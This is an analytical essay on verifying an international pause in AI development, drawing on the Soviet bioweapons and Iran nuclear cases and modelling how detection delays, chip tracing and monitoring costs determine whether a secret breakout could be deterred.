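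American officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept inspections, according to Cross (2021), and their negotiator described the Biological Weapons Convention as a "gentleman's agreement". They may also have thought they were giving up little, since the United States had already decided to renounce biological weapons.

At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme, which dated from 1928. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked under civilian cover, many of them in Biopreparat, a supposedly commercial drug organisation. The programme also had at least seven or eight standby factories, which Leitenberg says could have begun producing weapons on a very large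 scale within a year of an order to prepare for war.

Western governments knew very little about this. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists review of the standard history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, quotes their verdict that Western intelligence in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value". An anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 aroused suspicion, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the main institutes, defected to Britain. He revealed that the programme was ten times as large as British and American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By then the Soviet Union had been violating the convention for more than fourteen years.

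Even after the defection, Western governments could not get the programme closed. American and British leaders and officials raised it with Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Soviet documents show that he knew about it. In 1992, under American pressure, Boris Yeltsin admitted that it existed and promised to end it, but he left the officials who ran it in their jobs. Russia agreed that September to open its military laboratories to visitors, then let the talks on access drag on until they ended in 1996. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

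The civilian side went better. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and European governments paid to convert many of the institutes to peaceful work. The collapse and the funding gave those governments' staff access to laboratories that had stayed closed under the convention.

An American deception may have made matters worse. The FBI and the US Army used a double agent to falsely suggest to Soviet intelligence that the United States had secretly continued its own programme after 1969. The operation ended in 1971, before the convention existed. According to the review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history, it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating, but Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Either way, a government that expects its rival to cheat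 has an excuse to do the same, so such deceptions could be very harmful during an AI pause.

### Did the cheating pay?

The Soviet Union had a large advantage in biological weapons throughout this period, but it is hard to see how it could have used them. Its systems for delivering them could not reach the continental United States, and its engineers never completed a missile to carry them there. Europe and China were within range, but attacking Western Europe would have risked nuclear retaliation, and Soviet leaders could not threaten anyone with the weapons without revealing that they had broken the treaty. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish what the programme was for.

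The Soviet Union secretly violated the ban on biological weapons on an enormous scale for well over a decade, while the United States had given them up, yet it did not gain a decisive lead. This is mildly reassuring about hidden violations. But much of the deterrence came from American nuclear weapons, which might not deter a state with advanced AI.

The treaty probably did not create the exposure. The Soviet programme was already more than forty years old, and Soviet leaders approved its expansion before they signed. The United States had disarmed on its own initiative more than two years before the signing. Without a treaty, Moscow would probably have built much the same programme, with less reason to hide it. Insisting on inspections might have prevented any treaty.

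The convention may still have made Western governments less suspicious. There is little sign that it worsened their intelligence, since they had not known much about the Soviet programme before 1972 either. But it did not reveal the violation, which came to light because a scientist defected. The convention mainly helped by giving Western governments a legal promise to hold Moscow to once they knew.

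### Iran and the one-year target

Countries can use the same equipment to enrich uranium for power stations and for bombs. Iran insisted on keeping its enrichment programme, and no deal could remove its engineers' knowledge. American negotiators therefore aimed to lengthen Iran's breakout time, here meaning the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. In April 2014 John Kerry, the secretary of state, told the Senate that Iran's breakout time was about two months, and that even six to twelve months would be a significant improvement.

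In July 2015, Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000 and shipped almost all its enriched uranium abroad. It also accepted a low ceiling on enrichment and close monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the other governments lifted many of their sanctions. The Obama administration estimated that Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, had risen from two or three months to at least a year.

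A breakout time of two or three months was too short because the deal's own procedures could take almost three months to bring back United Nations sanctions. Inspectors could watch the declared enrichment plants continuously, but Iran could argue for up to 24 days over access to a suspicious site elsewhere. The dispute process could then take 35 days, and sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint to the Security Council. A breakout time of a year left about nine more months for the sanctions to have an effect, or for other governments to prepare an attack.

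The published estimates depended on analysts' assumptions about how well Iran's centrifuges worked, how quickly it could reinstall those in storage, and whether it had a secret plant. The existing stockpile also mattered a great deal, because partly enriched uranium would need much less further work. The estimates covered only the time Iran would need to produce the material for a bomb. Building a usable weapon would take longer, and a government might not want to risk war for a single bomb.

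Negotiators could estimate breakout time for Iran much better than anyone can for AI. They knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and inspectors had counted Iran's centrifuges. Nobody knows how much compute would give a country a decisive lead, or how far a better algorithm would reduce that amount.

### From a year to twelve days

President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran had already dismantled machines and given up its stockpile, whereas the United States could reverse its concessions almost at once. The agency's inspectors found that Iran kept to the main limits for another year. It began to exceed them in mid-2019, then greatly reduced the inspectors' access in February 2021 and started enriching uranium to 60% that April, close to weapons grade. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that breakout time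 had fallen from about a year in 2018 to about twelve days.

Sanctions could not work in twelve days, so only military force might still have stopped a breakout. Iran had also gained experience with more advanced centrifuges, and it would have kept that knowledge even if both sides had returned to the 2015 limits. Breakout time would then probably have been less than a year.

On 12 June 2025 the agency's governing board declared that Iran was violating its obligations to inspectors. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities and senior military leaders the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Israel said that Iran had been secretly moving towards a weapon, but the American director of national intelligence had testified in March that Iran was not building one. If that assessment was right, Israel attacked preventively, when Iran was close to having the material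 for a bomb but had apparently not decided to make one.

The attacks badly damaged the known enrichment plants but made breakout time harder to estimate. The agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the war began, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer check where the uranium was. In November 2025 the agency reported that it had been unable to verify the stockpile for five months. An early American intelligence assessment suggested that the strikes had delayed the programme by only a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Britain, France and Germany brought back United Nations sanctions in September 2025.

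### What the deal postponed

Even if everyone had kept to the deal, its main limits on enrichment would have expired in stages after ten to fifteen years. President Obama acknowledged in 2015 that breakout time might fall almost to zero by about the thirteenth year. Critics thought the deal therefore gave Iran a delayed route to a bomb. Supporters hoped the extra years would bring a longer agreement or a less hostile government in Tehran. The United States withdrew before that hope could be tested, and breakout time fell to days about five years before Obama's rough date.

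Without the deal, the danger would probably have come sooner. Iran had fewer than 200 centrifuges in 2003 and about 19,000 by 2013, when a temporary agreement slowed its programme during the talks. Israel had already threatened to attack. If the talks had failed, Iran might have come within days of having enough material for a bomb, or Israel might have attacked, several years earlier than they did. Iran might also have held back on its own, since American intelligence believed it had stopped organised weapons work in 2003.

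The deal also let Iran continue some research on better centrifuges, and sanctions relief gave its government more money. These concessions may have helped Iran move faster after 2019. But breakout time stayed at about a year while both sides observed the limits, and it fell mostly after Iran began to abandon them. The attacks came later, when breakout time was very short and inspectors could see much less than before.

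## How soon would a secret AI project be noticed?

The earliest sign of a secret AI project might be an odd electricity record or a remark by an engineer. Neither would justify sanctions, let alone an attack. The other side has to notice the sign, confirm what it means, decide on a response and carry it out, and the project continues in the meantime.

The earlier example of two rivals six months apart allowed ten months to discover a violation and four to respond. Suppose the ten months consist of six to notice a sign and four to confirm it, and the other four consist of one to decide and three to act. If the cheater needs twelve months to reach a decisive capability, the time runs out like this:

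| Stage | Months used | Months left |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a sign | 6 | 6 |
| Confirming it | 4 | 2 |
| Deciding | 1 | 1 |
| Acting | 3 | −2 |

The response window, the time left to respond effectively to a finding, is two months here, but the response takes four. The other side could make up the two-month difference by noticing, confirming or acting faster. If inspectors had a standing right to enter any suspected site, and confirmation took one month instead of four, the response would take effect a month before the project finished.

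These numbers are invented. Researchers have mostly estimated which sites inspectors could find, not how soon they would find them.

Confirming a suspicion and deciding how to respond depend more on procedure than on technology. Under the Iran deal, these two stages could use up most of the three months it took to bring back sanctions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), lists steps a government could take after an ambiguous finding: ask for an explanation, investigate, demand more intrusive checks, demand that the suspected chips stop running for a while, and finally impose partial penalties. Starting with the mildest step avoids an overreaction but takes time. Demanding a temporary shutdown early would be harsher, but it would also stop the project's progress if the suspicion is right.

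A government also has to work out whether to blame a company or the state behind it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring each government to report violations on its own territory, so that failing to report one would suggest the government was complicit. Officials may still explain the evidence away. The website Algorism points out that in the hypothetical failures Plan A describes, the monitoring works but the people responsible misjudge what it shows.

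### Tracing the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that inspectors could monitor declared chips and track new ones from the factory, even as dangerous systems come to need less compute. They are much less confident that inspectors could find existing undeclared chips.

New chips are easiest to follow because so few firms make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could follow each chip from these factories to a monitored data centre, and governments could halt production if inspectors lost track of the chips.

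Plan A estimates that the US and Chinese governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten explains that most chips sit in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and that inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. The estimate therefore assumes that those records are good and that the two governments can make the companies open them. Rodriguez and Cox similarly estimate that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare.

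Public records do not yet account for that many chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, about 78%, to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Plan A's 1.5% of the same total would be about 300,000. The lower figure is plausible because governments can demand records that Epoch AI cannot see, but ownership records do not necessarily show where a chip is.

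In Plan A's scenario, a hidden project has computing power equal to about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 0.25% of the world's total of about 200 million. Half of the world's total is used for AI research and development, so the open projects have about 200 times as much compute for research as the hidden one. This is the main reason Plan A estimates that the hidden project would need over a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

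That conclusion depends on compute driving progress more than ideas do. Plan A makes developers publish their research, so a hidden project would get many new algorithms without doing the research itself. Plan A therefore calls for the open projects to advance mainly by adding compute, which the hidden project cannot copy. If the open projects halted completely, even 100,000 hidden chips might eventually produce a dangerous lead.

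The larger a hidden site is, the sooner someone is likely to notice it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment, if they draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. They cite an automated classifier that recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. They think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if a government deliberately hid it, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study using public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

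There are also far more small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If a search method wrongly flagged one in every hundred innocent sites, it would produce at most 13 false alarms among the large sites, but 100 to 300 if the search had to include the small ones. Inspectors would have to check each false alarm, so small sites take longer to confirm as well as to notice.

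### Watching known data centres

Checks on declared data centres could be much faster. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking activities that use thousands of chips for months. Chips can record their own work, devices can intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors can measure things like power use. Employees can report violations, inspectors can interview employees, and intelligence agencies can look for evidence. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends many of the same measures, along with inspections of chip factories and a register of where chips are, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals.

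To check a limit on training compute, inspectors would start with the operator's declaration of what its chips did. They would repeat a sample of that work on computers both sides trust, and use power readings to estimate how much work the chips did in total. They would then check whether the unexplained remainder is large enough for a forbidden training run.

How accurately inspectors must account for computing work depends on the limit they are enforcing. Suppose an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and inspectors can account for 95% of the work in a data centre with 100,000 of them. The unexplained 5% would amount to about 5 × 10²⁴ operations a month. At that rate, a secret run would need well over a year to reach 10²⁶ operations, but in one month it could reach five times the limit of 10²⁴ in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. At the same speed per chip, the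 16 H100s that the treaty lets anyone keep unmonitored would need about five years to reach 10²⁴.

Another approach is to make known chips unsuitable for training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest grouping chips in sets (for example, of 128), with fast connections within each set and very slow connections to anything outside it. The sets could still answer users' questions, which involves sending little data, but they could not work together efficiently on a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology.

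Engineers have not yet built most of the more advanced tools. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox put its initial cost at under $10 billion. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected most methods to need years of research. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that Plan A's own assessment lists core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. The American think tank IFP has recommended building a fully verifiable data centre to test the technology. A government that signed a pause before these tools were ready would have to rely mainly on inspectors and informants.

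### People who might talk

Whistleblower programmes could start almost immediately. Baker and colleagues suggest regular meetings between staff and inspectors, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254, without counting many of the people who built and ran the data centres.

Suppose each of 300 people on a secret project has a 1% chance per year of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 95%. If AI systems take over most of the research and the project needs only 30 people, the chance falls to 26%. So an agreement that works well with today's large teams might work poorly a few years later. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them.

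The 1% figure is probably too high for a determined government, which would choose loyal staff and watch them. Dozens of institutes worked on Soviet biological weapons, yet only a defector revealed the programme's size.

Intelligence agencies don't need the cooperation of the government they are watching, so they may notice a project that inspectors have no right to visit. But a government may not want to share its evidence, because that could reveal its source. It might notice a violation early and still take months to persuade its allies.

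### Better algorithms

Any limit on compute gets weaker as software improves. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's December 2026 publication *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main driver of recent growth in AI capabilities. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates of training compute have typically been too high. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the limits in four proposals. Two of these would require a licence for training runs above 10²⁵ operations and ban only those above 10²⁷, so they would not have banned these Claude models outright.

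Scher and colleagues propose a much stricter limit of 10²⁴ operations. But if algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate they cite, developers could train a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations within that limit in a little over four years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms improve about sixfold each year, which would shorten that time to about two and a half years.

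Governments could keep lowering the limit, but then inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 H100s would need about ten months for 10²⁶ operations, and they would draw enough power for satellites to find them. If algorithms improve sixfold each year, a project could get the same result in the same time with about 1,700 chips after one year and fewer than 300 after two. Better algorithms can therefore lengthen the detection delay. They can also shorten breakout time, because a hidden project of any given size gets further each month.

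A slowdown would probably slow algorithmic progress too. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and Kaplan wrote in the same piece that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is right, a limit on large experiments would slow much of the algorithmic progress that would otherwise weaken the limit.

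The research ban that Scher and colleagues propose would be harder to check than a limit on chips, because a few people can work on an algorithm without a large building or an unusual power supply. Their treaty would rely mainly on interviews and whistleblowers.

Another commenter in the same discussion feared that researchers would eventually find an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware. He wanted to restrict the spread of that knowledge and station Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. A third replied that this would give both governments the algorithm, and either could run it without the other noticing. A compute limit would then offer almost no protection. Baker and colleagues also doubt that governments can prevent violations indefinitely. They think verification is more useful for monitoring frontier AI, so that people can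 prepare defences before dangerous capabilities spread.

### What inspectors might learn

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals seldom limit their weapons because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also learn secrets that would help their government attack. Sometimes no level of inspection satisfies both sides. They find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

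AI inspections could reveal where a country's data centres are, which would help an enemy choose targets. But Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, despite a similar risk. Careless inspections could also expose a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or the algorithms used to train it. A government whose inspectors stole these could shorten its own breakout time.

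One technical answer is Confidential Computing, a security feature in some chips. Both sides approve a test program, the hardware runs it on encrypted data, and only the result comes out, such as a pass or fail. In a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute has used existing versions of this feature to evaluate AI systems confidentially. Another is a small computing cluster that both sides guard so that large amounts of information can enter but very little can leave.

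Each bloc would still worry that the other had built a hidden weakness into the equipment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests passing each check through two processors, one from each bloc, and shutting the device down if their answers differ. Each bloc could also build the protective casing for the other's chips, which would give it a reason to make the casing as strong as possible.

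Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat current versions of Confidential Computing. Scher and Thiergart point out that more physical access can often make up for missing technology, but it also exposes more secrets. This tradeoff would therefore be worst for an agreement signed in a hurry, before better technology is ready.

Plan A would instead make most of the secrets public. Anyone could see every AI company's training code and experiments, although model weights and customer data would stay protected. Planned Obsolescence, a METR researcher's blog, argues that checking companies' practices would then be almost trivial, because rival researchers could look for themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, currently has to send companies carefully justified questions, and the companies can demand cuts before it publishes their answers. But full openness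 would wipe out very valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead over China. It would also reveal only what happens in declared projects.

### Open and closed countries

Compliance is asymmetric when one party keeps to the limits more fully than another or is easier to inspect. Americans often worry that a pause would bind the United States more tightly than China. Outsiders find many data centres through building permits and company documents, and the worldwide estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten use probably leave out some Chinese sites. A Chinese engineer would also take a much greater personal risk by reporting a violation than an American would. If the Chinese government cheated, it could therefore expect to go undetected for longer than the US government could.

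Chinese officials also have reasons to worry about a secret American project. The United States built the first atomic bombs in secret with more than 100,000 workers, so an open society can hide a large government project from the public, although Soviet spies found out about it. If the United States has more chips than China, it could run a larger secret project by hiding the same percentage of them. Nvidia is American, and TSMC and ASML are based in places friendly to the United States, so American officials could probably trace China's imported chips more easily than Chinese officials could trace American ones. Beijing might also doubt that an American promise would survive the next election, since the United States left the Iran nuclear deal after a change of president.

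China is probably better at keeping people quiet, and the United States is probably better at tracing chips. If so, identical rules would leave the two governments with different levels of confidence that they would notice a secret project in the other country. Negotiators could allow more interviews where public information is scarce and give China better access to American suppliers' records, but each government might consider the extra demands on it unfair.

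### Should the chips enforce the rules?

Aarne and Petrie study hardware-enabled guarantees, which rely on a small, tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip. In a verified agreement, this processor would provide reliable evidence of what the chip had done, and governments would respond to any violation. If the chips enforced the agreement themselves, the processor would block forbidden work, and no government could change the rules alone.

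Enforcement by chips might seem safer, but Aarne and Petrie think verified agreements would probably be more stable. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning a race safely is worth W, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability q, and otherwise the first side to cheat wins with probability v, cheating pays only when

W(1 − q)v > 1.

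If W is 1.5 and q is 10%, v has to be above 74%. If W is 2, a 56% chance is enough.

The detection delay affects v. Suppose a cheater's chance of winning starts at 50% and rises by four percentage points for each month before its rival can start racing. With W at 1.5, the cheater is better off cheating if the delay is longer than about six months. Under a verified agreement, the rival's chips are unrestricted, so it can start racing as soon as it discovers the cheating. If that takes five months, the cheater's chance is 70%, and it is better off complying. If the chips enforce the rules, the rival must first free its own chips from restrictions that the cheater has already escaped. If that takes another three months, the cheater's chance rises to 82%, and it is better off cheating.

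This argument assumes that a skilled government could eventually defeat the restrictions. If the restrictions held, nobody could cheat with those chips. Chips that enforce the rules would also be better if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive lead, because even immediate detection would come too late. Aarne and Petrie considered such a quick lead implausible in 2025. An intelligence explosion would make short violations more dangerous, although even the fast explosions that most forecasters describe would take months.

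Both designs depend on the processors being genuine. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one in every thousand from the production line in detail. If someone had tampered with 1,000 processors, inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of them. With 3,000, the chance would be 95%.

Neither design would control older chips that lack such a processor. Inspectors would have to register those separately, so in the first years of an agreement, how soon a secret project was noticed would depend mostly on how well inspectors could find existing chips.

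## How does the time left to respond change during a pause?

Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis when inspectors discover a violation, and do not specify what response would deter violations. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to fill that gap by modeling a leading country and a follower that agree to pause. Gan finds that the time to respond shrinks as the pause goes on, even if both countries keep to it.

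### Why a six-month lead can last a year

A follower advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing what the leader has already worked out. It can copy the leader's algorithms, for example, or train its models on answers from the leader's models, a method called distillation. Gan assumes that absorption closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, and calls that share δ. (In the earlier games, δ measured how much a party cared about the future. Here it measures only how fast knowledge spreads.)

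Suppose the leader halts when it is 60 points ahead on some scale of capability. The follower gains 2 points a month from its own research. Copying the leader's work closes another 13.3% of the remaining gap each month, which is 8 points at first, so the follower starts by gaining 10 points a month. It needs about twelve months to catch up, rather than the six it would take at its initial speed, because it has less left to copy as the gap narrows. After six months it is still 19 points behind and gaining only 4.5 points a month.

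In general, if the gap is G and the follower's own research adds a points a month, the gap shrinks at a rate of a + δG, which falls as G falls. The catch-up time is

T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a).

If the follower kept its starting speed, it would catch up in G/(a + δG) months, which Gan calls the raw lead. The actual catch-up time relative to the raw lead depends on δG/a, the ratio of what the follower absorbs at the start to what it discovers itself. The two times are equal if the follower absorbs nothing, and the catch-up time is twice the raw lead if it absorbs four times as much as it discovers, as in the example.

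Gan's inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. It puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of its progress comes from American models and algorithms. Gan assumes a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve, so absorption would have to supply about 80% of China's progress. If the raw lead were four months, the share would be 94%, and if it were eight months, 58%. Nobody has measured this share. It and all of Gan's later dates depend on judgements about the lead and the catch-up time.

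Six months is at least a reasonable figure for the raw lead. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Estimates vary, though. In July 2026, Axios suggested in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that a new Chinese model, Kimi K3, might have closed much of the gap. Four months later, Ahmed (2026) described a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

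### The gap stays the same while the window shrinks

Gan's pause begins once AI can do all the programming that AI research requires. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, which Gan treats as the final milestone. During the pause, both countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research, so the gap between them stays fixed.

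If the follower secretly restarts, the leader, still paused, must discover the cheating and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. Gan's response window is therefore the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. The window opens on the day the cheating begins, so any delay in detecting it shortens the time left to respond.

Chip factories keep running during a pause. Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. A country that restarts after a year can therefore do research twice as fast as it could have on the first day of the pause.

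In the 60-point example, a follower that cheated a year into the pause would add 4 points a month through its own research instead of 2 and catch up in about eight months instead of twelve. After two years, it would add 8 points a month and catch up in about five. Absorption doesn't speed up, because the gap hasn't grown, so the catch-up time falls by less than half each year. In Gan's full model, where research also accelerates as AI improves, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two.

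An observer who compared the two countries' best models would notice no change. A treaty could also become unsafe even if its inspection standard stayed the same. If inspectors needed ten months to discover a violation, they would be fast enough at the start of the pause, but a year later the follower could overtake the leader before they found the violation.

The growth rate in Gan's model is probably too high. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That figure covers new chips, while Gan's model uses the total stock, but the stock would eventually grow at the same rate if the trend continued. At that rate, the window in the 60-point example would take a year and a half to shrink from twelve months to eight. If the agreement also stopped the chip factories, growth in the chip stock would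 no longer shrink the window.

### How much monitoring would deter a breakout?

To find out when a pause becomes too hard to protect, Gan adds a prisoner's dilemma with the same four payoffs as before. A country gets 2.5 from a joint pause (C), 3.2 from a successful breakout (T), 1.0 from a race (R), and 0.6 from waiting while its rival advances (S).

The countries first decide how much monitoring to buy. Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings it would produce each month if somebody were cheating, and each country pays η for every unit of m. Findings arrive at random, so a cheater escapes discovery for a window of w months with probability e^(−mw). If a finding comes in time, the other country restarts, both race, and the cheater gets R. Otherwise the cheater gets T. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

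C ≥ T·e^(−mw) + R·(1 − e^(−mw)).

The monitoring bill is the same on both sides, so it drops out. Rearranging gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

A country also won't sign if monitoring costs more than it gains by pausing instead of racing, so neither will accept more than

m = (C − R)/η.

With Gan's payoffs, ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Gan sets η at 27, so each country will pay for at most 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month, or one every 18 months. The minimum rate of findings that deters a breakout equals this maximum when the window is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is longer, the countries can afford enough monitoring to deter a breakout, so Gan calls the pause supportable. If it is shorter, deterrence costs more than the pause is worth to them.

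The table assumes that the leader can restart at once. A race is worth 1.0 to each country throughout.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Value of pausing after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

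The window reaches the critical length at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout at month 24, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

Deterrence in this sense is weak. At the start of the pause, the weakest monitoring that still deters a cheater would take 31 months on average to produce a finding, and a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. It deters only because, compared with keeping the agreement, the cheater would lose more by failing (1.5) than it would gain by succeeding (0.7).

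More monitoring would help, but the countries would accept only enough to make a small difference. A breakout at the start would still succeed 51% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would require each country to give up 5.2 points to protect a gain of 1.5. A government that cared more about winning than Gan assumes, or thought itself better at hiding, might therefore cheat, and would more likely than not succeed.

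### What moves the date

The last supportable date depends heavily on the costs and delays that Gan assumes:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
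| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The final milestone is 36 months away at full speed | 19.1 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

Each month of delay in restarting shortens the supportable period by about four months, because each month of the pause reduces the catch-up time by only about a quarter of a month. If restarting takes more than 5.1 months, the pause is never supportable. After the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, the United States needed almost eight months to resume atmospheric tests. In the earlier example of a secret AI project, a government took four months to choose and carry out a response. With that delay, Gan's pause would be supportable for just under four months.

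Unlike the other figures in the table, the 31.8 months comes from the scheduled restart. Gan's pause lasts 36 months, and by month 31.8 a cheater no longer has time to catch up before the leader restarts. In the main example, the pause itself would therefore create a window of vulnerability of about thirteen months, from month 18.9 to month 31.8, when the countries won't pay for enough monitoring and the restart is still too far away to protect the leader.

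A shorter pause would avoid it. If the restart came less than 6.89 months after month 18.9, a cheater would always face either enough monitoring or too little time. On Gan's numbers, this is true of any pause of up to about 25 months. A fixed end date brings back the problem of cheating in the last round, but a cheater who cannot overtake before the restart has much less to gain from cheating. Gan also suggests an inspection standard that gets stricter every few months, which would suit an agreement that has to last longer.

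Slowing the follower would also help. If the leader protected its algorithms better and halved the follower's rate of absorption, the catch-up time at the start would rise from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by 25%, perhaps through export controls on chips, would raise the catch-up time to 13.5 months.

Plan A would do the opposite by publishing all AI research. In the 60-point example, doubling the rate of absorption would cut the catch-up time from twelve months to about eight. But publication could also let rival researchers do much of the inspectors' work, and cheaper monitoring would keep the pause supportable for longer. Gan's model doesn't show which effect would be larger, because the cost of monitoring and the spread of knowledge are separate inputs.

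### Matching each other's safety research

In Gan's simulation, the follower country learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. An agreement could require both countries to do the same safety research, and inspectors could check this along with the pause. A 36-month pause that both countries obey leaves a 2.3% chance of catastrophe in the simulation. Matching their safety research lowers that to 1.6%, a cut of 32%.

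Gan then applies the same percentage cut to the agreement game, where it lowers the risk during a joint pause from 10% to 6.8% and raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and both countries will spend more on monitoring, so the critical window falls from 6.89 months to 5.44. The catch-up time doesn't reach 5.44 months until month 25.5. Inspecting the safety research would also cost something, but the cost of each unit of monitoring could rise by up to 27% before the gain disappeared.

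This result depends on the safety gains ending with the agreement. Gan assumes that after a breakout the follower returns to its own, weaker safety programme, so only the joint pause becomes safer. But researchers wouldn't forget what they had learned, and a cheater could use it. If the risks of a breakout and of a race also fell by 32%, Gan's formulas would give a critical window of 12.6 months, and the pause would never be supportable, because cheating and racing would be safer too. An agreement would have to offer something that a cheater would lose, such as continuing access to the other side's safety researchers or test results.

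Inspectors might also struggle to tell safety research from capability research. The AI Futures Project expects most projects to mix the two, and proposes that companies publish the code and results of their required safety work so that none gains a private advantage. Gan assumes that safety research does not speed up the follower, so the model leaves out any capability progress from that research, which would shorten the window.

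### When the rivals are nearly equal

A follower with more compute relies less on copying, and its own research doesn't slow down as it approaches the leader. Suppose copying supplied 41% of the follower's initial progress instead of 81%, and the follower was still six months behind. At the start of the pause, it would need 7.6 months to catch up, and the pause would be supportable only until month 2.5.

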